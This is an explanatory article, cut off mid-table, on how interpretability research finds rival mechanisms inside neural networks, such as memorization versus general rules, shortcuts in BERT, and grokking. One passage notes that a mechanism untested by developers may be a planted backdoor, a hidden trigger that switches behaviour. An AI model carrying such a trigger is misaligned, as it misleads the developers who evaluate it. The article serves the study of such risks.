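# Competing algorithms inside one neural network and what decides which one controls an input

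## What does it mean for one network to hold several algorithms?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large collection of numbers, called parameters. A training process automatically adjusts the parameters until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. Developers choose the training process and the examples, but they do not choose the method the network uses to reach its answers, and they mostly do not know what it is. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest thinking of the parameters as implementing "neural algorithms", procedures that transform an input step by step into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to identify these steps.

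Training does not guarantee that a network learns only one algorithm per task. Several methods often give the same answers on the training examples. For example, a child can get 6 × 7 from a memorized table or by adding sevens, and a teacher can't tell which from the answer alone. A trained network can contain both a memorized answer and a general rule, or both a word-matching shortcut and a method closer to parsing the grammar. Which one produces the output can change from input to input.

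Here, a *mechanism* is a computation inside the network that turns some property of the input into a push toward an answer, and an *algorithm* is the abstract procedure that the mechanism carries out. A *circuit* is the set of network parts that do the computation, along with the connections between them. Researchers partly choose where a circuit ends, since single parts of a network often respond to several unrelated things. *Arbitration* is whatever process settles which of several mechanisms determines the output on a given input. It doesn't require a separate component that chooses between mechanisms, and may only be the addition of their pushes.

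*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Part of the computation goes from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affects the answer. But they also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skip the state. The two procedures run in parallel, and both favor the same word. The researchers saw parallel pathways in almost every prompt they investigated, although their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

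### How a transformer produces its next word

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study because it is small, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For each token in the text, it looks up a list of 768 numbers, which is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that position.

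The stream then passes through twelve layers. Each layer contains two kinds of part. *Attention heads*, twelve to a layer in GPT-2 small, copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at one position without looking at the others. Both kinds read from the stream and add their results back into it. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, write the update at layer *l* as

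$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where *x* is the stream, *a* the combined output of the attention heads and *m* the output of the MLP. The stream does no processing of its own. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), it is simply the sum of the original token's numbers and everything that the layers have added since.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, and adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7.

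The additive structure makes it easier to study rival mechanisms. A researcher can take the output of a single head, pass it through the final matrix, and estimate how much that head raised or lowered the logit of "Austin". The result is approximate because the model rescales the stream before using it. It also includes only the head's direct effect, not its effect through later layers.

### A mechanism in detail: the induction head

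The best-understood mechanism in transformers copies earlier text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", where an *induction head* raises the probability of "sat". This mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers.

A "previous token" head in the earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" preceded it. At the second "cat", the induction head in the later layer attends to the position whose record matches the current token, which is the position of "sat". It then copies "sat" forward, which raises the logit of "sat". This works for any pair of tokens, and researchers test for it with repeated strings of random tokens, where knowledge of English can't help.

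Direct experiments on small attention-only models support the claims that induction heads copy earlier text and that they account for most of the model's ability to pick up patterns from its context. For large models, Olsson and colleagues call their evidence for the second claim correlational. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second type of induction head that copies whole words or concepts and works in parallel with the type that copies single tokens. On ordinary repeated text, both types lead to much the same continuation.

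### Three ways to intervene

Watching a network run shows which parts are active, but an active part may not affect the output. To find out whether it does, researchers change something inside the network and see whether the output changes.

*Ablation* switches off part of a network by setting that part's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. The parts left on form a *subnetwork*. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the token-copying heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. The ablation exposed a second route that the models already contained.

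*Activation patching* is more selective. It replaces an internal value in one run with the value from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of one part, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved output in place of the original. If the answer shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", that part carries information about the landmark. Everything the two prompts share, such as being in English and asking for a location, stays fixed. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead locate the parts that carry information about the language.

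*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the residual stream to change a model's behavior. In one couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first line ends in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found internal activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed that activity and added the direction for "green" at the line break, the probability of the final word changed. The same intervention had no effect at any other position.

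All of these results depend on the experimental setup. A patching experiment supports conclusions only about the kind of prompt the researcher used. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing how one corrupts the input or measures the effect can also lead to different interpretations.

### Why the mechanisms have to disagree

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "iPhone was developed by Apple", then repeats "iPhone was developed by", and the model answers "Apple". The model may have recalled the fact from training, or an induction head may have copied the word from earlier in the prompt. Both would produce the same output, so the answer doesn't show which one happened. To separate the two, Ortu and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Here recall favors "Apple" and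 copying favors "Google", so the answer shows which prevailed. Such a prompt is a *conflict input*, meaning an input on which the candidate mechanisms would give different answers.

Conflict inputs can reveal differences that barely show up on ordinary tests. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) trained BERT, an earlier language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then ran twelve searches, each from a different random starting point, for subnetworks with half the model's parts. On ordinary test sentences, the accuracy of all twelve subnetworks was within about three percentage points of the full model's. They also tested pairs like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", where the second sentence repeats part of the first but does not follow from it. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% across the subnetworks.

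This matters for safety because developers test an AI system on a sample of inputs. Good behavior on the sample is evidence about whatever mechanism controls those inputs, but another mechanism may control the rest. That other mechanism may have arisen in ordinary training, or an attacker may have planted it as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches the model to different behavior.

A conflict input shows only which mechanism prevails when the two disagree. Concluding that the same mechanism also produces the answer when they agree requires extrapolation, which is sometimes doubtful because the conflict itself may change how strongly each mechanism responds.

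### Gates, sums and shared parts

Two mechanisms in one network could relate to each other in at least three ways, and the differences matter for predicting or changing the outcome.

A network might have a *gate*, a signal that turns one mechanism on and another off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has something close to this. In a chat, internal activity that Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer" is on by default, and activity tied to a familiar name suppresses it. The model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but it apologizes when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal in the Batkin prompt, the model named a sport, seemingly at random. The switch is not clean, though. The interventions had to be strong compared with the natural activity, and turning on the "unknown name" signal for Jordan was not enough to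 produce a refusal.

The mechanisms might instead form a *sum*, in which they all run and their logits add up. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found this pattern when Pythia-2.8b, an openly available language model, completes "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads respond to the Colosseum and raise the logits of words connected with it, including "Italy" and "Rome". Others respond to "country of" and raise the logits of many country names, whatever the landmark. "Italy" gets the highest total because both groups raise it. The heads that respond to the subject keep contributing even when their contribution is irrelevant, whereas a gate would shut them off. For example, one of them still raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt asks for his country.

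Two behaviors with *shared parts* use most of the same components and differ in a few, so they are not separate competitors. In the BERT experiment, Bhaskar and colleagues found the same nine attention heads in every subnetwork they examined, from those that handled some of the conflict sentences to those that always followed the shortcut. Deleting the shortcut's components from such a network would also damage any other behavior that depends on them.

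These arrangements can occur together. Every transformer adds up contributions at the end, so a sum is always present in a weak sense. Each case still requires checking whether an earlier part of the network has already turned off one of the contributors.

A sum can also look like a gate from outside. In an invented example, a model has only two possible answers, X and Y, both starting at a logit of zero. Mechanism A adds 3 to X's logit and mechanism B adds 2 to Y's, so the probability of X is e³/(e³ + e²), or about 73%. A cue in the prompt then halves A's contribution to 1.5 and leaves B's unchanged.

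| Invented example | Logit of X | Logit of Y | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| No cue, A removed | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| No cue, B removed | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Cue present | 1.5 | 2 | 38% |
| Cue present, A removed | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| Cue present, B removed | 1.5 | 0 | 82% |

The cue lowers the probability of X from 73% to 38% by weakening one mechanism, though both run before and after the cue. If the model always gives its likeliest answer, its output changes from X to Y, and an observer who saw only the answers might well conclude that the cue had switched the model from one mechanism to the other.

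### What it means for a mechanism to be in control

The table also suggests a definition of control. Mechanism A *controls* an input if removing A changes the answer and removing B does not. Without the cue, A controls the input, because removing A changes the answer from X to Y while removing B leaves it at X. With the cue, B controls it. This definition is based on intervention, so we can apply it without first deciding whether the arrangement is a gate or a sum.

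The definition works poorly when A and B favor the same answer. In a modified version of the invented example, both favor X, while a third influence gives Y a logit of 2. If A and B each add 3 to X's logit, removing either one leaves X as the answer, so by the definition neither is in control, although removing both would change the answer to Y. If they each add 1.5, removing either one changes the answer, so each passes half the test and fails the other half. The mechanisms combine by addition in both cases, and only the sizes of their contributions differ.

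Philosophers of causation call it *overdetermination* when an effect has two causes that are each sufficient on their own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that testing parts by removing them systematically misses such causes, and that neural networks contain many of them. Some networks also have backup parts that take over only after a researcher ablates the usual ones.

One remedy is to also run the test in reverse, starting with both mechanisms disabled and restoring them one at a time. When A and B add 3 each, restoring either brings X back, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. When they add 1.5 each, restoring only one does not bring X back. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used both tests to sort the connections inside GPT-2 small. They labeled a connection OR if only the restoring test found it,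 AND if only the removal test did, and ADDER if both did. Removing one connection from an OR group barely changed the output. In an ADDER group, removing two did significantly more damage than removing one. The sorting depends on the researchers' cutoffs, and they note that a mismatch between the two tests can put an ADDER connection in the wrong class.

One mechanism is clearly in control on some inputs, but not on others. When neither mechanism A nor mechanism B is clearly in control, it is useful to measure how much the probabilities change when a researcher removes A alone, B alone, and both together.

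## Are the rival solutions separate parts of the network, or do they share parts?

If a network contains both a shortcut and a better rule, a developer could delete the shortcut and keep the rule only if the rule does not depend on the shortcut's parts. The idea that rival solutions are separate came from experiments on very small networks. Later work on language models has mostly found shared parts, though the amount of sharing researchers find depends on the task and on how finely they divide the network.

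### Grokking

In *grokking*, a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples while still doing badly on new ones, then becomes accurate on new ones much later in training. At first, it seems to have memorized the examples. The later improvement is surprising because the network has no mistakes left to correct on the training examples.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied grokking on a task called sparse parity. Each input is a string of 40 numbers, all either +1 or −1. The correct answer is the product of the numbers at three fixed positions, which the network has to discover. A network that has found these positions can answer for any of the roughly one trillion possible strings, while one that has only stored its training strings can answer for just those 1,000.

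Their network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. They removed neurons, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, to find the smallest set that still gave the same predictions as the whole network. The number of neurons in that set is the network's *effective size*. It was large during the memorization phase and fell by orders of magnitude just as accuracy on new strings jumped. The final set had six neurons in three of five training runs and eight in the other two.

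Eight neurons make sense because three positions allow eight combinations of +1 and −1, and a network can use one neuron to recognize each. Merrill and colleagues also worked out a design that needs only six neurons. They suspect that their networks used something like these designs but did not confirm it. A four-neuron design also exists, but training never produced it.

Merrill and colleagues then looked back at how those few neurons had developed. They measured the overall size of each neuron's weights by their *norm*, the square root of the sum of their squares. Until shortly before the jump, the few neurons had about the same norm as the others. Then their norm grew rapidly while most of the others' shrank. After the jump, the other neurons on their own also became worse at reproducing the network's answers. The researchers concluded that two "largely distinct" subnetworks had competed,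 with a dense one in control first and a sparse one afterward.

Even in this setting, the dense subnetwork may do more than memorize. In a separate experiment, a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, answered some new sums correctly before it grokked addition. Its accuracy matched what swapping the two numbers and looking up the result among the training examples would give. For division, where swapping the numbers changes the answer, accuracy on new examples stayed near zero until the transformer grokked the task.

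### Circuit efficiency

Why would training replace a solution that already works? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an answer based on *weight decay*, a common training technique that penalizes large parameters. With weight decay, training tries to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}$$

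where θ stands for all the parameters, ‖θ‖ is their norm, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The error term keeps falling even after every answer is right, because raising the logit of the right answer brings its probability closer to 1. But larger logits usually take larger parameters, which increases the penalty.

Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. When a memorizing circuit and a general one both fit the training examples, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. Grokking happens if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. They checked this in a simulation with two lookup tables in place of real circuits. The simulation never generalized when they made the general table less efficient, and it generalized without delay when they made both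 tables equally fast to learn.

They think general circuits are more efficient because a memorizing circuit has to store each additional example, whereas a rule covers new examples without storing anything more. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient than the rule for very small training sets and less efficient for large ones, with a critical size in between. They tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the size of the training set in networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, but stayed flat in networks that used the general rule.

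The theory also predicted behavior that nobody had reported. If a network that has grokked continues training on a set below the critical size, it should go back to memorizing. This happened, and accuracy on new sums fell from 100% to near zero. As the theory required, the drop came at the same training set size regardless of the strength of weight decay. Near the critical size, a network might also end up with a mixture of both circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did something like this, and one of them settled at 83% accuracy on new sums.

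The losing circuit can disappear or only weaken, depending on how logits grow with parameters. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes can occur in their simplified model, where the logits of the two circuits add. To see why, suppose the general circuit needs a norm of 1 to produce a logit of 1, the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 2 for the same logit, and together they must produce a logit of 5. The penalty depends on the squared norms.

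- If logits grow in proportion to the parameters, the general circuit alone costs 5² = 25. If it produces 4 and the memorizing circuit produces 1, the cost is 4² + 2² = 20. Keeping some memorization is cheaper.
- In a four-layer network, doubling every parameter can multiply the output by 16, so the squared norm grows only with the square root of the logit. The general circuit alone then costs √5, or about 2.2, and the same split costs √4 + 4 = 6. Dropping the memorizing circuit is cheaper.

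This calculation assumes that the two circuits share no parameters. If they share some, shrinking one circuit also weakens the other, so training may not be able to replace one with the other.

Varma and colleagues note two further limits of their explanation. Grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, so something else must be able to have the same effect. The explanation also requires two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between, whereas predicting ordinary text involves many partial skills.

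Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, found that neither weight norm nor sparsity is enough to explain grokking, and that which connections the network keeps seems to matter more. They took the most important connections of a network that had already grokked, reset them to their values from before training, and trained only those. This subnetwork became accurate on new examples almost as soon as it had learned the training examples. Full networks with the same initial norm did not, and neither did equally sparse networks produced by other pruning methods.

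Another experiment started from a network that had memorized sums modulo 67 and removed connections without changing the remaining weights. Accuracy on new sums rose to 92%. The memorizing network's connections therefore already contained a general solution, which is some evidence against the idea of two separate subnetworks. But searching through individual connections can find well-performing subnetworks even in networks with random weights, so the memorizing network may not have been using the solution that the search found.

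### The competing-subnetworks hypothesis meets BERT

By 2023, researchers had a fairly clear hypothesis for how networks come to generalize, in which a network starts with several subnetworks that solve the task in different ways and one of them comes to dominate. Bhaskar and colleagues drew two predictions from it. The subnetworks should be *disjoint*, meaning they share no parts, and the network's effective size should shrink as it generalizes, because a small general subnetwork replaces a large memorizing one.

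BERT was a reasonable model to test this on because it shows a similar delay. When the researchers trained it on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second follows from the first, its accuracy on ordinary pairs leveled off early, long before its accuracy on harder pairs began to rise.

The harder pairs came from HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. One of its subcases swaps two nouns, as in "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". Another follows a sentence like "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" with "The tourists shouted". In the subcases that Bhaskar and colleagues studied, the second sentence never follows from the first, so a model that relied only on shared words would score close to zero.

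To find subnetworks, the researchers gave each attention head and MLP in BERT a mask, a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the part and 0 ablates it. They froze BERT's parameters and adjusted only the masks, so that the reduced network would match the full network's predictions while dropping a chosen share of its parts. They then rounded each mask to 0 or 1. All 12 searches kept every MLP, so the subnetworks differed only in their attention heads.

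Some half-size subnetworks did better than the full model on HANS pairs with an "if" clause. The subnetworks scored between 4.1% and 50.2%, and the full model scored 33.0%. The subnetworks also had different strengths. One scored 41.4% on swapped nouns and 18.0% on "if" clauses, while another scored 19.5% on swapped nouns and 50.2% on "if" clauses. When the researchers removed 70% of the parts, nearly every subnetwork failed on nearly every HANS subcase, but accuracy on ordinary pairs was 74–76%, compared with 83.3% for the full model.

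Both predictions failed, despite the earlier signs that the network was full of rival solutions. The subnetworks all contained the same nine attention heads. If the 12 smallest subnetworks had been selected at random, the expected number of heads common to all of them would have been below 0.0001. Heads that appeared often in the half-size subnetworks also tended to appear often in the smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean that both rank the heads in the same order.

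To test the second prediction, the researchers repeated the search on versions of BERT saved during training. They defined effective size as the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy came within 3 percentage points of the full model's. Effective size hardly changed on ordinary pairs, but on HANS it rose steeply as the model began to generalize, which is the opposite of what happens in grokking. The nine shared heads were already present just before that rise.

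Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the *heuristic core*. They argue that BERT first learns a few heads that detect simple features, such as repeated words, and then generalizes by adding heads that use those features.

### Why removing the shortcut heads makes generalization worse

For several of the nine heads, removal reduced performance on HANS. If the shortcut had been a separate competitor, removing its heads should have improved performance. The table gives the full BERT model's accuracy, in percent, after such removals by Bhaskar and colleagues.

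| Heads removed | Ordinary pairs | Swapped nouns | "If" clause | "Believed that" clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Three core heads together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Four of the nine heads mostly attend from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other. A shortcut can use these matches directly, by treating many repeated words as a sign that the second sentence follows from the first. A better method also needs them. To reject the pair about the doctor and the president, the model has to match "doctor" with "doctor" before later heads can detect that the doctor gives the advice in one sentence and receives it in the other.

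The researchers did not trace this second step in detail, so the example is an interpretation of the ablations. The interpretation fits the results for swapped nouns well. Removing the three heads in the last row one at a time reduced performance by 16, 18 and 41 percentage points, or about 76 in total, while removing them together reduced it by 83. On the other two subcases in the table, the joint loss was smaller than the sum of the individual losses.

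Some of the nine heads behave differently. Removing the core head in layer 10 raised accuracy on "if" clauses from 33.0% to 41.1%, so a few of the heads may work against the better method. Others attend to the neighboring word or to the marker that separates the two sentences, and their contribution is less clear.

The same heads may have been useful before BERT was trained on this task. Bhaskar and colleagues trained another copy of BERT to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and found eight common heads. Five of these were also in the first core, and the two most important overlapped with the most important heads from the first task. They suggest that BERT may have learned to detect repeated words during pretraining, its earlier training on large amounts of general text.

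### Wrong answers stored on top of right ones

In BERT the cruder solution came first, but in *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned the general rule first and memorized later. They trained small transformers on tasks with some deliberately wrong labels. The first task was four-digit addition, with 40,000 training sums. In the main experiments, 5% of these had a random incorrect answer, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. Every digit of the false answer differed from the true one, 5485, so no part of it could come from correct addition, and the model could only produce it by memorizing the example.

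The second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The model had seen that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. If the question is new, the model has to find Drew first and then Helen. Again, some training questions had the wrong name as their answer.

The addition model learned to add before it learned the errors. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabeled examples, although the training data did not include the correct answers to them. After step 5,000, it began to output the false answers instead. By the end, it had memorized almost all of them and still added new numbers correctly.

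Du and colleagues considered whether the model had switched to a separate mechanism that retrieved the false answer without doing any addition, or had continued to add and then overridden the result. To find out, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream partway through to show what the model would output if it stopped there. After the third of four layers, the most likely first digit was the correct one on about half of the mislabeled examples and the false one on about a tenth. After the fourth layer, it was nearly always the false one.

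So the right answer was present in the network, and something later replaced it. Memorization and addition could still run side by side, so this alone doesn't show that memorization depends on the addition. The researchers therefore extracted a circuit for each. They scored every connection in the network by *edge attribution patching*, a fast approximation to activation patching. It multiplies the change in a connection's value between two inputs by how sensitive the output is to that value. They then kept enough high-scoring connections to recover a set share, between 90% and 99%, of the full model's effect on the answer.

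The two circuits overlapped heavily, and the generalization circuit was often a subset of the memorization circuit. This overlap is stronger evidence of shared parts for the question task than for addition, where the memorization circuit included such a large share of the network's connections that it would contain almost any other circuit.

In a more direct test, the researchers erased information about the intermediate person in the questions, such as Adam's mentor, from the residual stream. The model became worse at answering new questions and also at recalling the memorized errors, even though memorizing a wrong answer doesn't require working out who the mentor is. The effect on recall was milder, which fits with other ablations suggesting that the model stores each error across many parts of the input.

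Recall of the memorized errors seems to depend on the addition mechanism, mainly without the reverse being true. When Du and colleagues took the MLP activity from an early version of the addition model, saved before it had memorized the errors, and put it into the finished model, recall of the errors fell sharply and correct addition hardly changed. They also saw the difference in single neurons, including one that responds strongly when a sum falls in certain ranges, such as 7,000 to 9,000. For 3536 + 4028, whose true sum is 7564 but whose training label was 6108, this neuron's activity dropped from 2.07 in the early model to 0.18 in the finished one. Its response to most other sums stayed about the same.

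One can therefore remove these memorized errors and keep the rule, because the model learned the errors later, as an adjustment to the rule. In BERT, the shortcut is hard to remove because it also came first, and the better method that the model learned later relies on it.

### Does sharing parts mean sharing an algorithm?

Two tasks can use the same part for unrelated reasons. Li and Subramani (2026) examined this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, then ablated each circuit to see which tasks got worse. When the circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit did. The average difference was 0.7 percentage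 points with one method of scoring parts and 5.4 with another.

When they instead divided the MLPs into individual neurons, a task's own circuit mattered 27 to 29 points more to it than other tasks' circuits did. But the neurons also varied a lot between examples of the same task. For a typical task, the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit. So even in the same model, researchers will tend to find that solutions share parts if they look at whole heads and MLPs, but not if they look at neurons.

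The ablations suggest that the overlap in BERT is not of this uninformative kind, in which the nine shared heads are ones that every computation needs. Removing three of them lowered the score by 83 points on swapped nouns but only 2.9 on ordinary pairs, a gap one would not expect if the heads were general-purpose. Similarly, the experiment that erased the mentor is better evidence of whether memorization depends on reasoning than the overlap between the two circuits is.

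Differences between circuits can also be misleading, because they may come from the method used to find the circuits. Li and Subramani found that circuits from two scoring methods on the same task had less in common than circuits from one method on two different tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports something similar for Pythia models.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* searched for circuits under five input conditions. Connections found under only one condition were unstable, and in the three smallest models 87–89% of them appeared in just one of three repeated searches. Most of the connections shared by all five conditions appeared in all three searches. With only these shared connections, the models gave the correct word 72–107% of the probability that the full circuits gave it. Some of the variety among subnetworks may therefore come from the search method.

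### Larger models

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated their experiment on two other models of about BERT's size. Results were similar for RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, which had 11 common heads. Results for GPT-2 were less consistent, as removing some of its common heads lowered accuracy on "if" clauses by as much as 13 points, while removing others raised it by up to 10. The researchers warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more might generalize differently.

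Du and colleagues trained a somewhat larger model on their addition task, using the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture (about half a billion parameters). It also computed the correct sum in its earlier layers and replaced it with the memorized error in later ones. Because they trained it from scratch, the result doesn't show how a model that already knew how to add would behave.

The closest evidence at 7 billion parameters comes from a different kind of experiment. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorization from general ability in OLMo-2 7B without looking for separate heads or neurons. They divided the MLP weights into *directions*, which are patterns of change across many weights at once, and measured how sharply the model's error curves upward along each one, averaged over many texts. Average curvature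 is high for directions that many inputs rely on and low for directions that serve only a few memorized passages, because changing the weights along those directions doesn't affect the model's error on most texts.

They then removed the low-curvature directions from the MLPs in three layers. This cut the share of a set of memorized training passages that the model reproduced word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. Accuracy on logical reasoning was 95–106% of its original level, and accuracy on answering questions from a supplied text was 93–99%. Accuracy fell further on recalling facts without a text, to 74–86%, and on arithmetic, to 66–74%. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

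Recitation and logical reasoning are largely separable in this model, even though both pass through the same MLPs. Arithmetic and factual recall are harder to classify. Merullo and colleagues note that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or exact calculation may depend on narrow, rarely used directions.

They also ran a version of the wrong-label experiment on image classifiers trained with 10% random labels. The edit raised the share of mislabeled training images to which the classifier gave the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose slightly. As in the addition model, removing the memorized errors left the general solution mostly intact.

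Other results from large models are mixed. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites evidence that verbatim memorization depends heavily on general language ability, but also that switching off attention in the highest layers can reduce memorization without hurting performance much. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test of recall against copying on Llama 3.1 8B and found that individual heads were much less specialized than in the smaller models.

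### When solutions separate

The grokking results and the BERT results may disagree partly because the networks differ. The sparse parity network has a single layer of hidden neurons, which all read the input directly. No hidden neuron can use another's output, so one solution could not have built on the other as BERT's did. BERT has twelve layers, and its later heads can use what earlier ones computed. Pretraining also gave BERT features to build on, while the parity network started from random weights.

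The training data differ too. In the parity task, memorizing and the general rule give the same answer on every training example, so the network can drop one of them without losing accuracy. BERT's shortcut gets only about three quarters of ordinary pairs right, so adding to it can improve accuracy. With wrong labels, neither solution is enough, because the rule can't produce the false answers and the memorized answers don't cover new sums. This suggests that solutions compete when they are redundant and combine when each does something the other can't. Nobody has tested this by changing one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

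*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) provides more direct evidence that the type of memorized material matters. The researchers trained small language models on children's stories, with 100 items repeated 128 times each so that the models would memorize them. In one version the repeated items were ordinary stories, and in the other they included strings of random tokens. The researchers then located and removed the neurons most responsible for the memorized text. This worked fairly well for the random strings, but for the ordinary stories it removed less of the memorized text or did more damage to the model's general ability. A story shares its vocabulary and grammar with everything else the model has learned, so the model can reuse the same parts of the network to memorize it, whereas it can reuse little for a random string.

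How the solutions are divided among the network's parts can also change during training. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes small transformers that could learn either a shortcut or the true rule. In models with two layers and two heads per layer, one head learned the shortcut early and another developed the true rule. But by the time the two-layer models generalized, 96–100% of their heads met the researchers' criterion for the true rule. In some runs, that share later fell to about two thirds.

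A network may keep a shortcut after it stops using it on familiar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that some small transformers, trained to classify sequences of brackets, classified unfamiliar sequences by the first bracket alone. Their accuracy on familiar sequences was too high for them to have used this rule there. The proposed explanation is a leftover circuit that training suppressed only on familiar inputs. This is a hypothesis, and the main evidence for it is that similar models rely on the first bracket for a period earlier in training.

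Developers could also try to keep solutions apart from the start. Ghosal and colleagues first let repeated stories change only certain neurons and all other stories change only the rest. The model learned more slowly, and removing the neurons reserved for repeated stories still made it worse on new stories, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence. Their second method, which worked better, switched on a separate small set of neurons for each repeated story during training, while all stories trained the remaining neurons. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the story-specific neurons closed more than half of the gap in prediction error between repeated and unseen stories, and the models still predicted new text as well as conventionally trained ones.

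## How do training data and training time decide which solution wins?

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and later switches to a general rule. Transformers that learn from examples in their prompts often do the reverse, working out answers from the prompt early in training and relying more on memory later.

*In-context learning* means using examples in the prompt to work out an answer, without changing the network's parameters. *In-weights learning* means using information stored in those parameters during training. Suppose a prompt shows a drawing of an unusual character with the label 24, then another drawing of the same character with no label. A network can match the two drawings and copy the label. If the character had the label 24 throughout training, the network can also recall it, and both methods give the right answer.

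Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning can be temporary. Their transformers first learned to answer from the prompt, then lost this ability and answered from memory, while the training error kept falling. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) describes a similar shift in MultiBERT, a reproduction of BERT. MultiBERT at first inferred a word's part of speech largely from its position in the sentence, and later relied more on the word itself. Early in training, its internal activity also carried information about the part of speech of random tokens, which it could only have inferred from context, but this information was gone by the end of training.

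### A task with two solutions

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied this change in a transformer small enough to analyze in detail, with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. The training data came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The researchers flipped and rotated the images to create 12,800 character classes, each with 20 drawings and a fixed label.

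Each training sequence contained two labeled drawings followed by a third, whose label the network had to predict. One of the first two always showed the same character as the third, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training. Four test sets distinguished between these two methods.

| Test set | Difference from training | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|---|
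| In-context | The labels are replaced by 0 and 1 | Copying the label of the matching drawing |
| In-weights | The prompt contains neither a matching drawing nor the right label | Recall without help from the prompt |
| Context-constrained | The right label is in the prompt, but next to a different character | Recall, possibly helped by seeing the label |
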